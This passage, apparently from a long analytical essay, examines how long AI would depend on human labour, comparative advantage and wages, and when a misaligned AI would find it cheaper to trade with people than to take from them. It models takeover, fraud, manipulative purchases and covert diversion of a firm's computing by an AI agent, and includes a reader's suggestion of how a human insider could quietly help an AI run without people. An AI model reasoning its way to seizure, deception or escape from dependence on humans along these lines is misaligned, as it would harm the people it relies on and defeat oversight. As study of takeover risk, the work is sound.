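*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, contains two very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years and could come much sooner. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

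Lee's main evidence is that robots have taken longer to spread than he expected. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He attributes this to some mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. For humanoid robots, he expects another 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and hundreds of millions of affordable machines.

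Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their AI rather than their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers would only have to build more of them. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. But he accepts that poor hands might matter less if the robots were very cheap and reliable, since people could give machines bigger knobs.

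The stronger part of Lee's case concerns repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth much, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts five years, about 50 million will be working at any time. If each lasts a week, there will be about 190,000. Lee says that learning curves make the cost of manufacturing fairly predictable once production takes off, but that nobody can predict reliability in the same way. He compares the problem to that of self-driving cars, which took much longer than expected to get from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them.

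Factories are far from making 10 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with very dexterous hands might each need three times as many reducers.

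### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee doesn't dispute this. They disagree about how far the number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do minor unskilled jobs while wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work, if people put up with it. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions.

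His reason is mostly geography. Robots may do 99 per cent of a job, but if the last 1 per cent happens at a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the AI going takes ten million full-time jobs and robots do 99 per cent of the work, leaving the equivalent of 100,000 jobs for people. If this work comes up unpredictably at 200,000 sites, and each site needs four people to keep someone on call day and night, the AI needs 800,000 people, most of whom are idle most of the time.

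An AI could reduce that number by closing remote sites or designing out the awkward tasks, and it would have no use for much of what the present economy makes. So Lee's argument shows that the number of people needed will fall more slowly than the amount of human work, but not where that number will stop falling. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track how the count changes. She wants the count because a takeover looks different once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, since a small group of willing or coerced helpers might then be enough.

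### What the technicians know

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

*The Silicon Leash* illustrates the value of such knowledge by comparing TSMC with Samsung, which uses the same ASML machines and has a comparable research budget. In 2025, more than 90 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips reportedly worked, compared with around 50 per cent of Samsung's. Samsung has been trying to copy the knowledge for years, so if these second-hand figures are right, doing so from outside is very hard.

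But an AI might be able to do without this experience by using more wafers. For the same output, a factory where 50 chips in 100 work needs 1.8 times as many wafers as one where 90 do. That is a serious handicap for a company with competitors, but an AI with no competitors could accept it. The comparison may understate the AI's difficulty, since Samsung has decades of experience of its own, and a factory run from textbooks alone might produce no working chips at all.

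Tacit knowledge is easier to pass on when the people who have it cooperate. According to the same essay, TSMC requires American engineers for its Arizona factory to train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. Cotra expects AI systems to get similar training, because companies will profit from training them on the technicians' work. If that doesn't happen, the systems may become good enough at learning to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

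Lee wonders whether automating the technicians would be very profitable, since they may not be what limits a factory's output. Cotra replies that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. If that shortage is real, chip companies have a reason to record what their technicians know and train machines on it. Doing so would lower R even if no AI were planning to do without the technicians.

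### Whether killing everyone early would be suicide

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that, in anything like present society, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, because the power stations would stop, the chips would wear out, and the engineers who knew how to make new ones would be dead.

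AI Impacts argues that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do all this itself, but that it couldn't be confident without trying, and that an AI with long-term goals shouldn't stake its future on skills it has never tested. Even robots with perfect hands might not be enough, since most humans have good hands and still find new skills hard to learn. If the AI did test itself first, people would be more likely to notice, because making semiconductors or running its own power grid is much easier to detect than lying about its goals.

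AI Impacts considers two further replies. The first is that the AI might enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needed. But these people are numerous and live all over the world, which makes them harder to control than a small group chosen for the purpose. The second is that the AI might not care whether it survived. In that case it probably has no long-term goals, which also weakens the usual argument that it would want to kill everyone for their resources.

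A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post thought it overstated the obstacles because it never looked at them from the AI's side, and so missed "obvious partial mitigations". The reader suggested imagining a human with the kind of influence that people might soon give an AI, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking how that person could help an AI run without people. Such a person could presumably stockpile chips and spare parts, pay for solar panels and fund a robotics project without looking sinister. Each of these steps would let the AI run longer without people, even if none made it self-sufficient.

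Other readers made similar points on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). One suggested that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or might inherit enough automated industry to have years to learn the repairs. Another pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have secured its independence first.

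The reply about detection also has a gap, because it holds only if an AI would have to practise chip-making and grid maintenance in secret. If Cotra is right about their incentives, the companies will ask AI systems to do this work, check that the systems do it well, and fix whatever goes wrong. The AI could then learn from this work whether it was ready.

The argument supports only a narrower claim, that an AI which understood its situation would have good reason not to kill everyone while it still depended on them. This would not protect people from an AI that misjudged its situation. One LessWrong reader imagines a fairly weak system that seizes computers and power supplies without thinking through the consequences, then needs maintenance and cannot reach anyone to do it.

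### Whether the dependence will last a decade

*The Silicon Leash* goes further and claims that any superintelligent AI will depend on human cooperation for at least a decade (10 to 20 years, according to its summary). The essay points out that ASML took 17 years and more than €6 billion to develop its machines. But ASML spent that time inventing the technology, and an AI that took over existing factories would not have to invent it again.

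The essay's other lead times are more relevant. A new chip factory takes three to five years, approving a new supplier of chemicals two to three, and a plant for processing rare earths seven to ten. Done one after another, these would take 12 to 18 years. But work on the factory can start before the rare earths are ready, and if all three projects run at the same time, they would take only as long as the slowest, seven to ten years. Even that delay applies only if the existing plants are gone. Otherwise, the delay depends on how soon machines could run them.

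Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They consider it clearly achievable for factories to be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible for them to be making 5 to 10 million. At the plausible rate, replacing 30 million workers one for one would take another three to six years, until between 2033 and 2036.

This calculation holds only if someone builds robots capable of most manual work by about 2027 and those robots last for years, which would take a good deal of luck. If Lee is right about hands and repairs, the dependence will last much longer than a decade. But the estimate also leaves out things that would shorten the dependence. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots. An AI also might not need to replace 30 million workers or match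 the quality of today's chips. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits line by line, are too slow for commercial production but simpler than ASML's, and an AI with plenty of time might settle for them.

Cotra also suggests that an AI might skip most of this industry by directing people and robots in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough clever AI systems would probably find some such shortcut eventually, but thinks this could plausibly take decades.

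A decade is therefore a reasonable guess at how long the dependence might last, but the essay gives no good reason to treat it as a minimum. Anyone relying on a full decade would be assuming that nobody finds a shortcut.

### Needing society and needing everyone

An AI that depends on human society for the next ten years does not necessarily need every human. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers means 50 million, that is about 0.6 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. These workers would need farmers, doctors, teachers and people to make their clothes. Even if each worker needed ten other people (an invented figure), the total would be 550 million, or about 7 per cent of humanity.

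*The Silicon Leash* argues that the dependence spreads much further. Chip-makers buy from companies that also supply makers of cars, phones and medical devices, and these companies may close if their other customers disappear. The AI would then need ordinary consumers to keep buying things. But by the essay's estimate, consumers accounted for $100–120 billion of the $656 billion that chip-makers earned in 2024, which is less than a fifth. An AI with enough money could also pay a supplier to stay open, if it acted before the supplier closed. The AI would probably need many more people than those who handle its chips, but this doesn't mean it would need everyone.

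The mistake can also happen within a single workplace. In the example at the start, losing all the technicians would cost the AI 140. If there are fifty of them and one leaves, the others can cover for a while, and the loss might be 1. Adding up R for each member would then give 50, which is well below R for the whole crew. So the AI's need for technicians as a group is very weak evidence that it needs any particular one.

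## When human work is worth more to an AI than it costs to sustain

An AI might hire people even for jobs it could do better itself, because it might have more valuable uses for its chips. In the same way, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. This is the principle of comparative advantage. The principle is sound, but some people have concluded from it that humans will always be able to earn a living alongside AI, which requires several further assumptions.

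### Hot dogs and buns

The standard illustration of comparative advantage has two countries, one of which is better at making everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) uses hot dogs and buns. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours of work and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, each of these batches takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

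Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns (18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns), and Sylvania works 50 hours to make the same (30 and 20). Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Both countries gain from trade because they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time each takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns per hot dog, even though it takes longer to make one. Trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and Yudkowsky's example uses a rate of 2. At 1.51, Freedonia would get almost all of the gain, and the theory doesn't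 rule that out.

### Better off than what?

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that a country that refuses to trade can still support itself. In David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. The post imagines that a dictator of England conquers Portugal instead. He would still do best by giving each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether this was good for the Portuguese would depend on what he wanted, and people who refused the work might die.

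*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human trades with a stronger AI. The human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human thus gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

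The AI therefore saves 10 joules by trading, enough to make half a video. If it instead took the human's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos, a thousand times as many.

The essay adds that if the human could make a hundred videos and the world would end that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. That figure looks too low. Success would bring the AI a million joules, while a hundred trades would save it a thousand, so it would need at least one chance in a thousand even if it lost only the trades by failing. It could lose much more than that, and models of seizure have to allow for this. But the essay's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact odds. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if something else already protects them from seizure, but it doesn't provide that protection.

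In terms of the earlier rule, comparative advantage can show that buying from a human costs the AI less than R, the cost of replacing the human's work. It does not determine T, the cost of taking, or whether the AI's best offer will reach the lowest price the person can live on.

### Limits on computing

Even if something prevents AI from seizing people's resources, people can support themselves by working for it only if AI faces some limit that humans don't. Otherwise, the AI could make more copies of itself to do the work. Dealing with people must also use fewer of the AI's resources than their work saves, and the work must be worth more than the worker's upkeep.

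In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case that the first of these conditions could hold. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every job. But AI needs computing power and human brains don't, so as long as computing power is finite, someone has to decide which jobs to use it for.

In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. Using the gigaflop for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

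The wage depends on how scarce computing power is. Suppose that five human appointments do as much good as one AI appointment, so replacing one human appointment takes a fifth of a gigaflop. The first row below uses Smith's figures, and the other two show what happens if computing power becomes plentiful enough that an extra gigaflop earns less.

| What another gigaflop would earn | Cost of replacing the human appointment | Most an employer would pay the doctor |
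|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

If the doctor needs $20 an hour to live, she can support herself in the first two cases but not in the third. Even in the third case, hiring her for $9 would benefit both sides, because the employer would save a dollar and she would have $9 more than if she didn't work, but she would still starve. People who infer from comparative advantage that humans will be fine often mistakenly take gains from trade as proof that the wage is enough to live on.

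In answer to the third row, Smith argues that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a society with more AI is richer, and its extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses. The value lost by diverting AI to lesser jobs would then keep rising without limit.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less cheerful result. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Wages approach

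wage = A × CEU

where A is the output from one more unit of computing power, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of computing power needed to replicate the worker's most demanding work. This is an upper limit for people whose jobs nobody bothers to automate, and they earn less. As computing power grows, A tends to fall, but it levels off above zero. Smith is therefore right that abundance alone won't drive wages to zero, but in this model it won't keep raising them either. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting technology raises the output from both computing power and human work. Wages could then keep growing.

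Restrepo explains why AI wouldn't leave any essential job entirely to humans for long. The supply of human work is fixed while everything else grows, so the economy would run short of whatever only humans made. AI would then have to make it too, and AI's cost of production would set the price. Workers' share of total income also shrinks towards zero. If human work is equivalent to one unit of computing power and machines supply nine, workers get a tenth of all income, but if machines later supply 999, workers get a thousandth, even if their wage stays the same.

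### The cost of supervising people

Smith's argument depends on the AI saving time by delegating. Let d be the time that the AI would need to do a job itself and s the time it would spend explaining the job to a human and checking the result. If the AI's time is worth v and the human's wage is w, the AI gains

v × (d − s) − w

Suppose a surgeon's time is worth $10 a minute, and she can either spend 30 minutes writing her letters or 5 minutes briefing a secretary to write them. Delegating saves her 25 minutes, so she would pay the secretary up to $250. An AI might write the same letters in one second and need two seconds to check a human's version. Delegating would take it a second longer, so it would lose out even if the human worked for free, and the loss would grow as its time became more valuable.

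A reader of the LessWrong post makes a similar point about a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Even if the parent is busy, it's hard to name a price that would make the offer attractive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the model's simplifying assumptions break down in cases too far from the ordinary.

This problem is less serious for physical work. An AI without a robot at a pumping station cannot replace a pump there, but it could talk a mechanic through the job in an hour. People who repair things will therefore probably remain worth supervising for longer than people who write letters. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives another reason to expect this. Moving around and handling objects may take far more computing power than mathematics, in which case essential physical work could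 stay with humans for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stopped growing.

### Land, energy and horses

Restrepo also proves that, in his basic model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving to the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved.

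The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also requires other scarce resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. For example, they would need land to farm, and an AI company might want the same land for solar panels. The theorem's comparison with being left alone would then offer little comfort, because people might not be able to afford the land they would need to support themselves.

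Smith makes much the same qualification. When he republished his essay in 2026, he complained that many readers thought he had promised good jobs for everyone. He had claimed only that such jobs were possible, and that one way to preserve them might be a limit on AI that didn't apply to humans. That limit could be a shortage of computing power, or laws restricting how much land and energy data centres use. He now presents the essay as an argument for such laws, and thinks the real economic danger is that AI will leave too little land and energy for people.

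Even without AI, markets have sent local resources to richer people far away. Smith notes that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

Smith gives two reasons for optimism. Energy isn't the only constraint on making chips, so buying up all the energy wouldn't produce unlimited AI, and governments would probably step in before people starved. Neither is very reassuring if the AI is misaligned and has escaped human control. The difficulty of making chips would protect wages only until the AI could expand production by itself, and the AI may not obey a government's limits. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. He imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut, but an AI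 that makes electric motors would value haircuts only if they helped it keep the people who supply its copper.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) shows how a fixed supply of land can push wages down. It uses a standard formula for output,

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, including AI that can do human work, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

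wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Suppose, with invented exponents, that a is 0.6 for labour, b is 0.3 for capital and c is 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its old level. If capital, such as machines and buildings, also increases tenfold, the wage falls only to about 79 per cent. Because the supply of land is fixed, the wage keeps falling as labour and capital grow together. It reaches half its old level after both have grown a thousandfold, and a quarter after a millionfold increase.

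Better technology could make up for this, and Epoch AI thinks it may for many years. It can't for ever, since productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, and the observable universe contains far fewer atoms. In an economy that relies on human workers, starvation eventually makes workers scarce, which stops wages from falling. Where AI can replace them, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. The essay's guess is that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and about two in three within 100.

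Horses are the usual example of workers whose wages (their hay and stabling) stopped being worth paying. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but according to Smith, their stables took up urban land and their care took up people's time, and both became more valuable in other uses once there were motor vehicles. A reader of the LessWrong post puts the number of horses in the United States at around 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The post objects that horses were never trading, because they couldn't refuse. That is a fair objection to using horses as a test of Ricardo's theory, but they still show that a useful worker can cost more to keep than the work is worth.

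Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that humans are in a better position than horses were. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI might be worth a thousand human programmers but only two human economists. One more human economist would then free some AI to write programs, where its advantage is greater. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools such as tractors. And people own the AI, so they will spend some of the new wealth on things that other people make.

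Tabarrok concedes that the first of these advantages doesn't guarantee good wages, because what humans produce might become so cheap that they earn less despite producing more. The third disappears if a misaligned AI controls the wealth. People would still differ from AI in what they are good at and could still learn to use its inventions. This would make them harder to replace than horses were, but it wouldn't ensure that replacing them costs more than feeding them.

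Comparing an AI with one person at a time can also underestimate what people are worth. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Their model penalises weakness in either skill, so a coder or writer working alone scores only 1.8 overall, but a team with equal numbers of each scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat each of these people but lose to the team. If it improved to 6 at both, it would beat the team too. Anyone with enough computing power could then run more copies of it, so scarcity would no longer keep human wages high.

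Human skills might also decline. Carvalho suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that people who expect to lose to AI may stop investing in difficult skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Replacing people with machines could then become the more efficient use of energy, even in jobs where people had a comparative advantage. He presents this scenario as unlikely but very bad.

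### Ants and sheepdogs

Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate well with them, not because they are weak. Ants could clean cafeteria floors and the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls, and chase pests off crops. Even if they had no skills, it could be worth giving them something to leave a kitchen, since that would save us the trouble of killing them. To trade, they would only need to understand a message like "go over there and we won't kill you" and remember enough to keep the agreement.

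Grace also points out that AI might become very powerful before it can do everything humans do. For a time, people could then be weak but still useful in many small ways, and AI could tell them what it wanted.

But people communicate quite well with some animals and still don't bargain with them. A sheepdog learns what the farmer wants and what it will get for doing it. The farmer decides how much to feed it, and breeders keep the puppies that are easiest to train. The dog gets food, shelter and perhaps affection because it is useful, but it has no say in the terms.

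Communication makes a creature useful without giving it bargaining power. It makes coercion easier as well as trade, because a slave-owner also has to tell people what to do. People have more bargaining power than dogs mainly because they can hide what they know, do a job badly on purpose, or agree not to work below a certain price. An AI could get around much of this bargaining power by building a machine to do the work, so it wouldn't need to breed more obedient humans.

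### Selling work and owning a mine

All of this concerns people who sell their work. Low wages may not harm someone who owns a copper mine or a power plant, since her income comes from the ore or the electricity. Suppose a thousand people farm a valley, and each grows food worth 12 a year and needs 10 to live. Suppose also that an AI would pay up to 50,000 a year to rent the valley for solar panels.

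If the farmers own the valley, they can rent it to the AI for as much as 50 each, stop farming, and be much better off. If a landlord owns it, the farmers can pay at most 2,000 in rent and still have enough to eat, so the landlord rents it to the AI instead and the farmers have to leave. They still have a comparative advantage in something, but they need to find someone who will pay them at least 10 a year for it.

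Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, apply the more optimistic version to the whole economy. They argue that full automation will probably make wages collapse, but that it will also make most people much richer, because people have other sources of income, including investments. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Their reasoning still holds for people who own enough, provided they can keep what they own.

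Now suppose the AI could seize the valley for the equivalent of 5,000 a year. It would pay the farmers no more than that, or 5 each, even though the panels made the land worth 50,000. Farmers who owned the land would refuse, since they could make 12 each by growing food, and the AI would take the valley.

Yudkowsky argues that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native American land. The LessWrong post adds that Ricardo's model implies Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully and leaving the land alone, but they may have gained more by taking it. In practice, Europeans bought furs and deerskins for generations while also taking land for their spreading settlements.

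Workers have to be alive to do their jobs, but a power plant produces as much electricity after its owner dies as it did before. The owner may live far better than any of the plant's engineers as long as others respect her title, but if they stop, the AI has more reason to keep the engineers alive than to keep her alive. Comparative advantage doesn't protect her title or her life, because it is only a theory about who should produce what.

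## When taking is cheaper than paying

What protects a mine's owner, if anything does, is how much it would cost to take the mine from her. The earlier rule calls this cost T. It covers much more than the price of an attack, because an AI deciding whether to seize the mine would have to allow for:

- the direct cost of the attempt, such as equipment, guards and bribes
- the chance that the attempt fails
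- what the AI would lose by failing, apart from the mine itself
- the damage a successful attempt would do to the mine
- the output lost afterwards, for instance because the engineers leave

Suppose a mine is worth 100 to the AI, and an attempt to seize it has a 70 per cent chance of success. If it fails, people retaliate by shutting down some of the AI's data centres, which costs the AI 200. (These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) Leaving the remaining costs aside, an attempt is worth on average

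0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

Buying the mine for 89 would gain the AI 11. The AI does better to buy at any price under 90, so T is 90. But T falls quickly as an attempt to take the mine becomes more likely to succeed.

| Chance of success | Average gain from seizing | Most the AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | 100 |
| 70% | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 70 | 30 |
| 99% | 97 | 3 |

In the first row, seizing the mine loses money on average, so the AI would pay up to the mine's full value. An owner who won't sell for less than 20 can still make a deal when the AI has a 90 per cent chance of success, but not when it has a 99 per cent chance.

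The costs left aside matter most when the AI is almost sure to win. Suppose the attempt itself costs 5, a successful one does damage worth 15, and the engineers' departure loses another 20. With a 99 per cent chance of success, an attempt is then worth only about 57, and the AI would pay up to 43 instead of 3. The owner's ability to fight back gives her little protection against a very strong AI, and she gets more from the damage a fight would do to the mines and the engineers it would drive away.

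### Theft without a war

People who argue that an AI would find it cheaper to trade often count the cost of war but overlook theft. Suppose the AI could forge a transfer of the mine, again with a 70 per cent chance of success, and would only be fined 20 if it failed. The forgery has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, so the AI would pay no more than 36 for the mine. If the forgery succeeds, the pumps keep running, and the engineers stay because they think the mine has a legitimate new owner. T is the cost of the cheapest method of taking, so the high cost of war doesn't protect people whom the AI can defraud cheaply.

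Manipulation may cost even less, and it can look like an ordinary sale. An AI that convinced the owner that her ore was nearly gone might buy the mine for 15, and she might never find out. How often this would work depends on how persuasive AI systems are, which researchers can test.

Punishment won't stop every theft either. In Thompson's simplest model, people punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than the loss. If investigating each theft costs 8, an AI could safely steal 5 from each of a thousand owners, unless the owners shared the cost.

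Unlike force, fraud depends on institutions, since a forged deed is worth something only while courts and banks act on deeds. An AI that relied on fraud would have a reason to keep those institutions working, though not to keep them honest.

An AI may also steal from a business that it already runs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that quietly diverts some of a firm's AI capacity to its own purposes. Heavy diversion reduces the firm's demand for software engineers, so their wages fall. Cheaper engineers make the remaining capacity more valuable to the firm, so diverting more of it would hurt the firm more. This restrains the agent only if it has a stake in the firm's success, for example because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. An agent with such a stake may steal some of the capacity but stop well short of taking all of it.

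### Thompson's three cases

Thompson asks whether a similar stake could restrain an AI that nobody can punish. In the rest of his model, the AI is so strong that its thefts never fail and cause it no direct loss. T then consists almost entirely of the output lost afterwards, and he considers three situations in which losing that output might be enough to restrain the AI.

| Situation | Why total theft might not pay | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
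|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can flee to a rival AI | They take productive capacity with them | Skims a share every year | Steals everything, and they flee |
| One AI rules and humans can't leave | They have less reason to produce | Taxes them every year | Steals everything, then takes what little they make |
| The AI has only one chance to take | They have produced only enough to live on | Pays in advance for more | Ignores them |

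The first two situations share the same mathematics. Let S be what the AI gets in a year by stealing everything, M what it gets in a year by taking a moderate share, and s what it can still get in each year after a total theft. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taking a moderate share every year is worth M/(1 − δ), and stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers moderation, or is indifferent, when

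δ(S − s) ≥ S − M

The left side is the future income the AI would lose by stealing everything, and the right side is what it would gain this year. If S is 100, M is 40 and s is 10, the AI is moderate when δ is at least two thirds. When δ is 0.9, moderation is worth 400 and total theft is worth 190. When δ is 0.5, they are worth 80 and 110.

When humans can flee, s is low because they move some of their capacity to produce zinc to a rival's territory. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them. He assumes that people leave for good after a single total theft, and that the rival takes less. Both assumptions fail if the rivals collude. People also have to be able to move what the AI wants. The crew of a zinc mine could cross a border, perhaps with some of their machines, but they couldn't take the ore.

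In the second situation nobody can leave, and s is low because people who have lost everything don't bother to make much zinc. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on people's output benefits when they prosper. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI might seize all physical capital and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. Thompson would reply that zero is rarely the most profitable level if people produce something the AI wants and have to be fed and motivated to produce it.

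He expects an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore criticises proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. Such an AI might be less inclined to seek power, but if it got power anyway, it would be more likely to take everything at once.

Thompson's optimism about patience depends on humans continuing to produce something the AI wants. He argues from comparative advantage that they will, but a patient AI is also more willing to invest in replacing people. Suppose it could pay 500 once to install machines that produced 100 a year without people. In the example above, installing the machines would be worth more than collecting 40 a year in tax if δ were above 0.88. An AI with δ below two thirds would rob the humans, one with δ between two thirds and 0.88 would tax them, and a more patient one would replace them.

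The third situation is based on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can take from humans only once, perhaps because many other AIs have a claim on the same zinc, so it has no future income to protect. Humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. They foresee that the AI would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal.

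The AI can then ignore the humans or pay now for zinc that they will make later. Suppose the zinc would be worth 60 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and ignoring the humans would be worth 45 because the AI could use its time elsewhere. Let β be the value it places on a gain one period later, as a fraction of the same gain now. The AI pays in advance if 60β is at least 45, so β must be at least 0.75. If another source of zinc made ignoring the humans worth 58, β would have to be at least about 0.97.

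Thompson calls this the bleakest of his situations, yet it is the only one of the three in which the AI pays for zinc. In the other two, the AI gets more by skimming or taxing than by buying, because moderate theft does it no harm. But the AI's willingness to pay depends on some favorable assumptions. The game ends when the humans deliver the zinc, so the AI can never take its payment back. The humans also act as one, whereas in practice someone might produce a surplus in the hope that the AI would rob somebody else. And if the AI could force people to work, refusing to produce would no longer protect them. Thompson discusses enslavement only as a variant of the second situation, in which the AI has a lasting stake in its slaves.

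He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The example with the machines shows that replaceable humans can lose their protection even if the AI is extremely patient.

### Taking from the weakest first

Thompson's AI is already strong at the start. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) begins with an AI that wants paperclips and has no power. It has to spend resources to gain power, and it compares the resources it would need to become a little stronger with what it could then take.

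Gans borrows the setting from Piccione and Rubinstein's model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People are lined up from weakest to strongest. If f(s) is what the person with strength s owns and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to maximise

(everything owned by people weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI keeps taking from people as long as the next person owns more resources than it must use to become strong enough to rob them. It must also have already taken enough to supply each new step. The first step must therefore require no resources, and Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI beginning by persuading people or trading with them.

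Suppose there are ten groups of people, each owning resources worth 10. Overpowering the weakest group costs nothing, the next costs 2, the next 4, and so on. The fifth costs 8 and the sixth costs 10, so the AI robs the five weakest groups and has no reason to rob the others. If the groups instead own 10, 12, 14 and so on, from weakest to strongest, each owns 10 more than it costs to overpower, so the AI robs all ten.

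This model ignores how useful a group is. A group keeps its property because robbing it costs too much, whether its members run a chip factory or do nothing. The model also assumes that groups can't form alliances. If the five weakest groups could combine their strength, robbing them might cost more than they owned, and the AI might never start robbing anyone.

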